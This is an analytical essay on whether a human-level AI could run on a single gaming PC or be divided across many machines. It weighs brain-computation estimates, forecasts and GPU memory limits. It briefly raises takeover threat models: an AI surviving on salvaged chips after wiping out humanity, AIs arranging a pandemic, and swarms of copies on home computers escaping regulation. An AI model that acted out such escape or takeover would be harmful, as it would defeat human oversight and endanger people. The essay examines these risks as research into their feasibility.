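# Could a human-level AI run on a home PC, and could it be spread across many machines?

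## What exactly do the two claims say?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI that does intellectual work as well as a capable person. Estimates of the hardware it would need differ enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said it would not be surprising if people eventually got such an AI running on a 1995 home computer. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus have leaned towards about a thousand of today's best gaming graphics cards.

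Some accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe rest on one or both of two claims about the hardware a human-level AI needs. The home-PC claim is that one good home computer is enough. The spreading claim is that the AI's algorithm can run across many machines at once, so that no single machine has to be powerful. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued for the home-PC claim and gave it a 75% probability for a gaming PC then on sale. The spreading claim appears in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay about which computers would be too small to be dangerous. It raises the concern that, whatever limit a government sets, people can join computers below the limit into a cluster above it.

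People who study catastrophic risk ask about this because the answers bear on who could have a human-level AI and who could stop them. Byrnes gives four reasons for asking. The answers affect whether governments could monitor and regulate such an AI, whether an AI that had wiped out humanity could keep itself going on salvaged chips, whether human-level AI is feasible at all (some sceptics think it would need an impossibly large amount of computing), and whether the world already holds far more chips than the AI would need. Byrnes had seen a figure of 130,000 sales for the best gaming card of the day, apparently mostly to individuals. If that card is enough, the hardware is already in private hands. Under the spreading claim, the same worry would apply to much weaker machines, so the essay on hardware limits recommends setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level thought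 dangerous.

### What it takes to run a model

Most of the vocabulary comes from language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that a computer learns from data and then keeps fixed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in late summer 2026, has 27 billion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

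Training finds the model's parameters, and inference is running the finished model. Training takes far more computation, but how much more is disputed. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of that engineer's work, whereas Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, put the equivalent ratio for AI at perhaps several hundred million. The home-PC claim is only about inference, so it could hold even if training the model took a data centre months.

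A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words. To write one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or about 54 billion operations for Qwen 3.8 27B. Each such operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, and a processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The graphics processor, or GPU, does most of this arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's argument, runs at about 83 trillion FLOP/s.

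A home PC usually runs short of memory before it runs short of computing power. To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the graphics card's memory, and at 16 bits per parameter, a common format, 27 billion parameters fill 54 GB. No gaming card holds that much. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. The four-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. Exactly four bits per parameter would give 13.5 GB, but quantised files generally keep some of their numbers at higher precision. The same article warns against simply comparing the file size with the card's memory, because the model also needs room for its context, the text it is currently working on.

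Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can fetch from its memory. A model like Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, so the card has to fetch the whole 17 GB each time. The newer RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, which allows at most about 105 tokens a second if the model writes one token per pass. The card's arithmetic speed alone would allow nearly 2,000. GPUs in general have this imbalance. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, estimated that the GPUs of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes in that time, a ratio of about a thousand to one.

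A mixture-of-experts design can ease the bandwidth problem because each token passes through only a small part of the model. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might use 5 billion of them per token. At four bits per parameter, it still needs 50 GB of memory, since the next token may use any part of the model, but the processor fetches only 2.5 GB for each token. The design therefore suits machines with plenty of slow memory better than gaming cards, which have a modest amount of very fast memory.

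The last term, latency, matters only when there is more than one machine. It is the delay before a message sent from one place arrives at another. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a message from London to New York, some 5,600 km away, needs at least 28 milliseconds. In that time an RTX 5090 could read the whole quantised Qwen model almost three times. Better equipment can let a connection carry more data, but it cannot reduce the delay below the limit set by the speed of light.

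### The home PC of late 2026

"Home PC" here means a high-end retail gaming computer with one consumer graphics card. The reference cards are the RTX 4090, chosen because Byrnes used it, and its successor, the RTX 5090.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1 TB/s | about 1.8 TB/s |
| Arithmetic at 32-bit precision | 82.6 trillion FLOP/s | 104.8 trillion FLOP/s |
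| Memory left over with the four-bit Qwen 3.8 27B loaded | about 7 GB | about 15 GB |

The arithmetic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, which describes the RTX 5090's 27% improvement over the RTX 4090 as sizeable but not massive. The RTX 4090 had improved on its own predecessor by 132%. Bandwidth rose by nearly 80%, which is the more useful gain for running language models. TechPowerUp lists the RTX 5090's maximum power draw as 575 watts, which an ordinary wall socket can supply.

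No newer consumer card has replaced the RTX 5090. In October, Bendle (2026), in *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*, still called it the best consumer card on sale, amid rumours that Nvidia would discontinue it. The next generation may not arrive until 2028, according to a leak that Ahmed (2026) reported in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. So the best home hardware has gained about a quarter in arithmetic speed and a third in memory since Byrnes wrote, and may gain nothing more for a year or two. If the home-PC claim becomes more plausible over that period, it will be because of better algorithms.

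The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but its average price later reached about $5,000, according to TechSpot. The median was $4,299 in June 2026, and by mid-September retailers' own stock was almost gone and third-party sellers wanted $6,500 to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Stock returned in November, with prices at Newegg starting from $6,599, more than three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A shortage of memory chips caused the increase. Windows Central (2026) even found a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99, less than the card cost alone. These prices don't affect whether one such card could run a human-level AI, but they do affect how many people own one, and few homes now have a PC that contains one.

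### Human-level by what standard, and when?

The home-PC claim can be nearly trivial or very bold, depending on what "human-level" means. People use the term for three different standards: passing set tests as well as an educated person, doing a professional's whole job (including the parts nobody wrote down), or doing original science.

For Byrnes, a human-level AI must be able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computer design. Very few humans meet that standard. Byrnes chose it because it seemed about right for the danger in question, which is that one or a few AIs with that ability could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new and deadly pandemic.

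The forecasts on Metaculus use a much lower bar. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked how much computing power it takes to match human intelligence at roughly human speed. Any of three achievements would count: fully emulating a human brain, passing a strong version of the Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation), or reaching "human parity" as a separate Metaculus question defines it. In the parity test, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, everyone may use the internet, and the machine passes if it outscores at least two of the students.

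Most people, including physics graduates, would fail that exam, but passing it requires only two hours of good answers and no discoveries. By late 2025, the forecast from about 2,800 people on *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) had reached a 96% chance of a pass. Byrnes thinks an AI could plausibly pass and still be a paradigm shift away from any AI that poses a direct threat to human survival.

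The forecasts imply more hardware for the lower bar, though one would expect it to need less. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Byrnes considered too high by a factor of at least 3,000. The median has since fallen to 9.9 × 10¹⁶, with 127 forecasters. That is still about 950 RTX 5090s by the 32-bit rating in the table, or perhaps a tenth as many at the lower precision that AI programs mostly use.

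Byrnes's tentative explanation is that the two bars require different kinds of machine. A very large language model, similar to those of 2023 but bigger, might pass the exam by brute force. Original science at von Neumann's level would need new ideas, which might also greatly reduce the computing power needed to run the AI. If so, an AI that clears the lower bar could be the bigger of the two. In any case, the forecasts vary too widely to settle the matter. In an earlier snapshot of the same question, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a factor of more than 60,000. A single gaming card can reach the bottom of that range at low precision.

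The home-PC claim depends as much on the date as on the level of ability required. If somebody builds the first human-level AI next year, it may barely run on the largest cluster in the world, and the claim would then be false of it. Byrnes doubts that the first one would need so much hardware, because researchers do far more of their experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, and a start-up or a university group might find the method first. After some years of refinement, the same abilities might need a small fraction of the hardware. Byrnes's claim is about that later stage, three years after it is widely known how to build an AI of von Neumann's calibre. He assumes that the AIs themselves do little of the refining. The wait would be shorter if they helped, and longer if a few people kept the method secret. The Metaculus question allows five years from the first demonstration. Yudkowsky's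 timescale is much longer, since he guessed that people might need a hundred years, or a thousand, to get close to his 1995 computer.

The third date is the present, and testing can show whether a gaming PC can run the AI of December 2026 and how good that AI is. A disappointing result would not refute Byrnes, because his claim is about an algorithm that may not exist yet, and an impressive one would not prove him right unless the AI could also do original science.

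Speed is another condition. An AI that thinks as well as a person but takes a month to do an hour's thinking is human-level in one sense, but too slow for urgent work. Byrnes's claim about the 2023 gaming PC requires human speed, while a second version, about a gaming PC on sale in 2033, requires only a fifth of that speed.

### Three meanings of "spread over many machines"

As an example of the spreading claim, the essay on hardware limits concludes that thousands of Raspberry Pi 4Bs could be combined into the equivalent of IBM's Watson, a machine it describes as probably dangerous. A Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a pack of cards, does around 13.5 billion FLOP/s and has 4 GiB of memory. Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did 80 trillion FLOP/s and had 16 TiB. Matching it would take about 6,000 Raspberry Pis for the arithmetic and 4,096 for the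 memory.

The sum is correct, but it leaves out the network. Six thousand small computers can match Watson's computing power only if they all stay busy, which depends on how often each one needs data from the others. That depends on what is being spread across the machines, and there are three possibilities.

One way to spread an AI across many machines is to divide the model. Each machine holds some of the parameters, and together they run a single AI that none of them could hold alone. The machines must exchange messages to produce every token, so network latency slows the whole system.

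An AI could also be spread across many machines as a group of cooperating copies. Each machine runs a complete AI, and the copies divide the work by sending each other text. Text takes little bandwidth, and copies can work for minutes or hours between messages, so network speed hardly matters. It is uncertain whether a thousand copies of the same AI would achieve much more than one.

The remaining candidate is scattered training, in which many machines jointly produce a new model. They must repeatedly synchronize changes to billions of parameters, so the amount of data they exchange is a problem as well as the delay.

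A writer who says that an AI could "spread across the internet" may mean any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A computer virus that copies itself to a million machines shows that copying is easy, but this has no bearing on whether a million machines can work together to run a single AI.

### Neither claim implies the other

If spreading an AI across machines means dividing one model among them, all four combinations of the two claims are possible. For example, if human-level AI had the size and structure of Qwen 3.8 27B, both claims would be true. The 17 GB file runs on one RTX 5090, and it could also be split evenly between two computers with older 12 GB cards.

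Now suppose the AI is equally small, but thinking at human speed takes 10,000 short steps a second, and each step needs the previous step's results from every part of the model. One card might manage that. Machines on opposite sides of the Atlantic would complete only about 36 steps a second, because each exchange between them takes 28 milliseconds. The home-PC claim would then be true and the spreading claim false.

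For the reverse case, take an AI the size of LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter it fills 548 GB, which is 23 RTX 4090s' worth of memory by the calculation in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*. No home PC could hold it, but 23 of them could, passing each token's work down the line from one machine to the next. Allowing 24 milliseconds for each card to read its share and 28 for each message, a token would take a little over a second. That is slow, but it works. (The essay adds that lower precision would probably do. At four bits the same model would fit on three cards.)

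Both claims are false for an AI that needs thousands of data-centre GPUs in constant contact with one another. It would be too big to run on a home PC, and its parts would need to communicate too much to be spread across machines in many homes.

Cooperating copies are an exception to this independence. A swarm of complete AIs on people's gaming computers is possible only if both claims are true, because each computer must be able to run a whole copy. If the swarm ran in a few dozen data centres instead, only the spreading claim would have to be true. Training a model across many machines doesn't settle the home-PC claim, because ten thousand home PCs might together train a model too large for any one of them to run.

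## How much computation does a human brain do?

Nobody can measure how much computation an undiscovered algorithm needs, so estimates are usually based on the human brain. People pass exams, do professional jobs and make scientific discoveries with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, roughly a thirtieth of the maximum power draw of an RTX 5090 graphics card. If a certain amount of arithmetic could reproduce what a brain does, that amount would be enough for human-level AI, provided somebody could write the software.

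In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Byrnes's argument for the home-PC claim starts from this report.

The brain does not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so it has no FLOP/s rating to look up. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge around is a steel one. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but you can't learn from the steel bridge how few a cleverer design would need.

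The same estimate of the brain's computation can be used whether "human-level" means matching a graduate student on the Metaculus exam or matching John von Neumann, because brains differ far less than people's achievements do. Carlsmith cites a finding that the number of neurons varies by about 10–50% within a species, which hardly matters when the estimates themselves differ by factors of thousands.

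Carlsmith tried four methods. The mechanistic method counts the brain's signals and estimates the computation needed to model them. The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method calculates the most computation that physics allows on the brain's energy supply. The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information around.

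### Counting the signals

A brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send each other electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike, and the size of that effect is the synapse's weight. Much other chemistry goes on inside each cell, but it can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out most of that chemistry.

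For the mechanistic estimate, Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low figures are 10¹³ spikes arriving at synapses per second and one operation per spike, and the high figures are 10¹⁵ spikes per second and 100 operations per spike.

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier authors assumed. Some used a rate of about 100 spikes a second. Certain neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have the energy for all neurons to do it. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

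The computation needed per spike depends on how detailed the model of the synapse is. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition. The effect of a real spike changes over some 20 milliseconds, as channels in the cell membrane open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, estimated that modelling this change takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for other effects the simple model misses.

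Besides signals at synapses, an estimate has to include working out when each neuron fires. This takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model, which for 100 billion neurons again comes to 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning, which changes the weights, would roughly double the computation if the brain's method resembles the one that trains artificial neural networks. The brain also has slower signals, such as chemicals that spread through whole groups of cells, but Carlsmith guesses that modelling these would add little.

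These ranges match partly because of how Carlsmith built them. He started with one FLOP per spike, then considered what allowing up to 100 times more would cover. The resulting range reflects a judgement about which models are plausible, not the error in a measurement.

### How much detail does a model need?

Carlsmith counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, this requires 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ FLOP/s even if each update takes only one operation.

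Individual neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models suggest. In a 2020 experiment that Carlsmith describes, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Running one such network for each of the brain's neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty seems to come from one type of receptor, called NMDA, because a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough once they removed the receptor's effects.

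Carlsmith does not put much weight on this result. The experimenters themselves thought a smaller network could probably do the job, and they were predicting the neuron's voltage and spikes perhaps more precisely than the brain's tasks require. Predicting a thing can also take far more computation than the thing itself could perform. Forecasting a hurricane, for example, may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to run a supercomputer's calculations. The experimenters suggested a better test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn that, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would start to look much too low for a whole brain.

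The cost climbs much further if a simulation has to include the brain's chemistry. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made estimates for different levels of detail in a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into software. Carlsmith quotes several of their figures:

| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, each treated as a unit | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
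| The chemicals of the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most people expected emulation to require a level of detail between individual spikes and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that the workshop attracted people with particular views. A human-level AI also only has to perform the same tasks as a brain, without reproducing its workings as an emulation must, so most of the table is irrelevant to the home-PC claim unless the brain's fine chemistry turns out to matter for thinking.

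Modelling every synapse could also be unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may use many of them to carry one piece of information, but a computer does not need that redundancy. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be summarized with about ten variables. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, but adds that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

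A working model of a small nervous system would help settle how much detail matters. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle seemed to be that researchers did not know enough about what the neurons were doing, rather than a lack of computing power.

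### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method estimates how much computation a machine would need to do the same job as part of the brain, so it requires less knowledge of how the brain works. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres, and Moravec allowed ten detections a second for each, because people stop seeing separate images at about that rate. Multiplying these gives 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, and Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

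But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. For example, it anticipates the path of a moving object, and it responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes need much more computation than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith puts it at roughly 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody has shown that smaller networks would fail to predict the spikes.

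Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes what the retina sends. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition program, takes about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does a lot besides labelling pictures, and the program makes mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith's middle guess is that labelling takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain's, and that a program that labels pictures as well as people do would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Those guesses imply 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his inputs "very made-up" and is not sure that the percentage makes sense.

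Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has used both approaches. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each, a rate at least 200 times Carlsmith's, to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In a 2005 book he started from software that locates the source of a sound. It needed 10¹¹ calculations a second for a job that he assigned to about 0.1% of the brain, so he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The book also gives 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating a brain closely enough to preserve someone's personality.

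Moravec and Kurzweil both arrive at 10¹⁴, but their agreement is little reason for confidence because each figure depends on a guess about how much of the brain a small piece of software replaces.

### What physics allows

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, published by the physicist Rolf Landauer in 1961, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Resetting a bit that might be 0 or 1 to 0 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of a computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the disorder that leaves the bit must go elsewhere, as heat. The minimum heat per bit erased is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature.

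At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. When a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can recover the original numbers from it. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer running on the same power as the brain could do no more than about 10²¹ such operations a second. Efficient designs for 8-bit multiplication erase about 512 bits, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

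This ceiling is not firm, because brains may not do ordinary arithmetic, and a computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run backwards. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the maximum number of bits it can erase per second. Their best arguments relied on their belief that the brain's hardware uses much more energy than the physical minimum, and had little to do with Landauer's principle itself.

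Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the Metaculus question on human-level computing, would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If it has, the brain could be doing something like 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or more, and the home-PC claim would be hopeless. Byrnes replies that this expectation is "not really based on anything". A typical spike in the cortex uses enough energy to erase more than ten billion bits at that limit, and it is hard to see how a spike could be doing that much computation. Much of the energy goes to running ion pumps along the axon, which only moves a signal. Byrnes has the better case because he can identify where much of the energy goes.

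### Carlsmith's conclusion

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same research, describes two attempts at the communication method. In one, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's ability to move information with that of a V100, an Nvidia GPU that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain looked comparable or worse, which suggests that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less might be enough.

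AI Impacts, a research group, got a much higher estimate by comparing the brain with supercomputers. A standard test measures how many links per second a machine can follow through a random network, and the eight machines in the comparison did about 500–600 FLOP/s for each link per second. AI Impacts counted every spike at a synapse as one link, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not check either of them.

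He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He warns that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The estimates assume a machine that has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. They don't show which actual computers would be good enough, so the claim about a home PC needs a separate argument about memory.

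### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes accepts the mechanistic method but thinks Carlsmith applied it too cautiously. He prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵. He says the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounded up several inputs and didn't account for the many neurons with far fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better estimate of the average firing rate than 1. His range for spikes arriving at synapses is therefore 10¹³–10¹⁴ a second. The top of that range is a tenth of the top of Carlsmith's.

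Byrnes uses Carlsmith's minimum of one FLOP per spike. He cites a paper in which the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs, which would take even less computation, though he suspects they also do other things.

Byrnes then argues, more radically, that simulating neurons is the wrong way to run the brain's algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also multiply them by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires, but this is slower by orders of magnitude. Counting spikes and synapses may be like counting the operations in that simulation to estimate how much computation multiplication needs.

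In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet emulators that were good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Judging by clock speed alone, the perfectly faithful emulator needed about 120 times as much computation as the playable ones.

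Carlsmith gives a similar warning using the V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the true figure.

Byrnes would divide his estimate by perhaps 100 to allow for this, which would lower it to 10¹¹–10¹² FLOP/s, though he says he has no justification for the factor of 100. He would also take off a little for jobs that an AI doesn't need, such as smell, and an uncertain amount because evolution has had hardly any time to adapt the brain to science. He treats these discounts as a safety margin and keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound".

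The calculator analogy shows that counting parts can greatly overestimate the computation needed, but not how large the overestimate is for the brain. A programmer can ignore a calculator's transistors because we know the calculator is multiplying, but nobody understands the brain's algorithm that well. If each spike at a synapse is a step in that algorithm, as one multiplication is a step in a longer calculation, then running the algorithm without simulating the neurons would save very little computation.

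### Sparse spikes and dense chips

Even if 10¹⁴ is the right number of operations, a GPU may not be able to do them at full speed. GPUs are fastest at dense arithmetic, in which they multiply large grids of numbers and use every entry. The brain's activity is sparse, because most pairs of neurons are not connected and most synapses are idle at any given moment.

One reply published with Byrnes's essay accepts 10¹⁴ spikes a second as a fair estimate and calculates how much computation they would take on a GPU that processes a full grid of possible connections, including those that don't exist. Even among neighbouring neurons in the cortex, at most about a tenth of the possible connections exist, so a grid for 10¹⁴ synapses would have at least 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Processing the whole grid 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Another reply assumes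 68 trillion synapses, each updated a thousand times a second, and gets 6.8 × 10¹⁶.

Carlsmith's estimates also assume that idle synapses require no computation. Present hardware does waste computation on them, but he regards this as an engineering problem, since some companies are designing chips that skip multiplications by zero. One of them, Cerebras, has estimated that ordinary chips waste 50–98% of their multiplications when running artificial neural networks. His position is reasonable for a report about computers in general, but it gives less support to the claim that a human-level AI could run on a home PC, because a gaming card is built mainly for dense arithmetic, which includes the zeros.

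Byrnes replies that an AI need not copy the brain's wiring. He compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that runs on ordinary GPUs. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes perhaps 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a tenth of it does comparable work with words and concepts, then a thought lasting 0.3 seconds uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3.

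The critic estimated that GPT-3 uses closer to 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and considered the two roughly equal, given how uncertain all the numbers are. The critic thought the brain has such a large and sparse network because it has to learn from little data. The language areas of a human brain learn from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed. Dense models can be smaller because they train on far more text.

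The objection holds against running a brain-like network on a gaming card. It is much weaker against AI in general, since the language models of 2026 run on dense arithmetic and do a lot of work that used to require a person. Whether it holds against Byrnes depends on what is needed to meet his high bar, science at von Neumann's level. If that needs the brain's way of learning from a few examples, and only a huge sparse network can learn that way, then 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a fairer estimate than 10¹⁴.

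### Is the brain really an upper bound?

The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible with as much computation as a brain does. Byrnes describes that amount as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, but the bound applies only to the best possible algorithm. Until somebody discovers the brain's algorithm, or another that is equally good, an AI could need far more computation than a brain.

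According to Byrnes himself, the home-PC claim is most likely to fail because researchers miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with enormous computers, and still haven't found the principle several years later. He considers this unlikely because he thinks a small team could get the important features of the brain's design right by trial and error. People who expect AI to stay less efficient than the brain for a long time think evolution has filled the brain with intricate machinery through something like millions of lifetimes of training. The disagreement over the home-PC claim is largely about which of these views is right.

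The brain may use the physics of its cells to do some of its processing with few resources. An analogue circuit, for example, can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors by using the physical behaviour of currents, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. If neurons rely on many such shortcuts, a digital computer might have to do a lot of arithmetic to reproduce their results.

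The brain is a very poor guide to how much computation some tasks need. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a huge number of spikes, and a computer does it with one FLOP. Less trivially, Christiano observed in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a network of fewer than 50 million parameters is probably enough for superhuman chess and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both. But he also told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to the maximum possible efficiency on at least some tasks. Nobody knows whether original science is more like chess or more like the tasks the brain does efficiently.

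The estimate of the brain's computation therefore doesn't limit how much the first human-level AI might need. It is a better guide to what a refined one would need, though that could be less than the brain uses.

### The range compared with one RTX 4090

The next table shows how many RTX 4090s each estimate would require, at the card's 32-bit speed of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, if arithmetic were the only constraint.

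| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the hundredfold discount | 10¹¹–10¹² | about 0.001–0.01 |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range, low end | 10¹³ | 0.12 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range, high end; also the dense-arithmetic objection | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 24 million |

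Lower precision narrows the gap. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for modelling synapses, and an RTX 4090 can do up to about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second if the arithmetic is dense. One card could then just about supply the computation Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, but the high end of his range would still take about a hundred cards.

One gaming card falls within the plausible range, so human-level AI need not require an impossible amount of computing. But Carlsmith's figures alone don't justify Byrnes's 75% confidence. That much confidence also depends on his assumption that running the brain's algorithm would take less computation than simulating its neurons, and nobody can check how much less until somebody understands the algorithm.

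## How much memory would it need, and how fast?

A gaming card could be fast enough at arithmetic to run a human-level AI and still have too little memory to hold it, or too little memory bandwidth to read it in time.

### Why memory can run short first

A GPU can do about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. The essay *memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in ai* works out what this means for a large model running on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

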